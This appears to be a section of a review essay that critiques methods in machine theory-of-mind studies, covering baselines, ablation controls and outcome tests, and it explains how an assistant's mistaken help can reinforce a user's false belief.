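In knowledge tracing, claims about hidden states often failed when researchers compared them with a simple baseline, removed the supposed evidence or looked at outcomes. The same checks are useful for claims about beliefs, as Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) show in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They simulated pedestrians who each walked to one of 24 places and wrongly believed that up to five of those places were closed. A neural network learned to infer the pedestrians' preferences, beliefs and destinations from their routes.

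The network inferred beliefs correctly 76% of the time. A program that always answered "believes it is open" would have been right at least 79% of the time, because at least 19 of the 24 correct answers were always "open". Doering and colleagues therefore prefer F1, a score that combines the share of false beliefs the network found with the share of its reports of false beliefs that were correct. The network scored 33%. Always answering "open" would score zero, but always answering "closed" would score roughly 20% to 31%, so the network did only slightly better than a trivial rule.

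| Study | Simple baseline | Control that removes the supposed evidence | Test on outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruan and colleagues | A prompt to reason step by step | Partly: beliefs and profiles taken from other cases | Solutions scored by a language model |
| Starace and Soule | Chance and simpler networks | None | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | None | None reported |
| Das and colleagues | An assistant that announced problems in full | None for the estimate of awareness | Problems that people caught |
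| Doering and colleagues | Each pedestrian's past visits | A network without the part that infers beliefs | None |

As a control, Doering and colleagues removed the part of their network that inferred beliefs, which changed the accuracy of predicted destinations by less than one percentage point. Removing the part that inferred preferences lowered accuracy substantially. When the researchers changed the belief estimates by hand to mark a pedestrian's destination as closed, the network became less likely to predict that destination. This shows how the network uses the estimates, but not that they are correct.

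The baseline for BASIS was a prompt to reason step by step. It gave GPT-5.6-Sol a solution score of 26%, compared with 37% for the prompt about the user's state of mind, so not just any extra reasoning would have helped as much. In the control, giving models the user's correct belief and profile generally improved their solutions, while giving them another user's belief and profile made solutions worse on average.

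But the user's belief is false in every BASIS case, so a model that is told the belief also learns which part of the request to distrust. Asking the model to look for the belief may have a similar effect. Because the user is never right in the test, an assistant that always suspects a mistake isn't penalised. In the sample of real conversations, 53 of the 100 instructions were complete and correct, and such an assistant would have questioned those too.

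The missing control matters in the drone experiment because the two assistants differed in more than their use of the estimate. The standard assistant had used up its speaking time before the latest problems arose and announced none of them, while the planner announced 83%. An assistant that saved time for late problems but ignored the briefings might have achieved part of the gain. Das and colleagues propose varying the estimate's accuracy next, which would show directly how much the estimate contributes.

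Only Das and colleagues measured an outcome for people. BASIS scored proposed solutions without anyone trying them, although human experts mostly agreed with the scores on a sample of 300. Zhu and colleagues reported which kind of help each simulated user received, but not whether the help got more of them to the right place. An obvious comparison would be with an assistant that reminds every user just before the turn.

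### When mistaken help changes the evidence

An assistant that acts on a wrong estimate also affects what the user does next, which becomes evidence for its next estimate. Suppose the assistant reinstalls the programmer's package and reports success. The programmer now has good reason to think the package works, so when the error returns, he looks for a fault in his own code and asks for help with that. If the assistant accepts that the fault is in his code, it will move even further from the real cause.

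A clarifying question can have the same effect if it is based on the mistake. Asking which version of the package to install implies that installing it is the right solution. The programmer will then name a version, which reveals nothing about the environment.

Partial success can also strengthen a false belief. In one BASIS case, a cook tries to make soup by dissolving sesame paste in a pot of boiling water, although the paste is meant for a dipping sauce. It doesn't dissolve. He then mixes a little in a bowl, where it turns creamy, and concludes that his method works and only needs to be scaled up. One language model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste blend with the water. Another told him that the paste was not a soup base. The first suggestion might have produced another small success that seemed to confirm his belief.

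BASIS can't measure this effect because it fixes each user's history before the tested model answers. The drone experiment largely avoided it because every scene began with a new briefing.

When Zhu and colleagues' assistant calculates how likely a user was to take an action, it includes the help it had just given. To see why, suppose users with good memories turn the right way 95% of the time, and forgetful users do so 50% of the time without help but 95% of the time after a reminder. An assistant reminds a forgetful user before each of five turns, and she gets all five right. If its calculation leaves out the reminders, each correct turn multiplies the odds that she has a good memory by 1.9. Starting from even odds, it would put the probability that she has a good memory at 96% after five turns, and would stop giving her the reminders she needs. The experts in the Lumière studies made a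 similar mistake when they took users' reactions to their advice as confirmation of their guesses.

Including the reminders removes the error, but only if the assistant correctly models how people respond to them. Zhu and colleagues assumed that users always believe a reminder and follow directions only when they are unsure what to do. Real users may ignore reminders or follow directions out of habit.

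Even with a correct model of how users respond, the assistant would learn nothing about her memory from the five turns in this example, because both kinds of user do equally well after a reminder. To find out whether she still needs help, it would sometimes have to withhold a reminder and risk letting her take a wrong turn.
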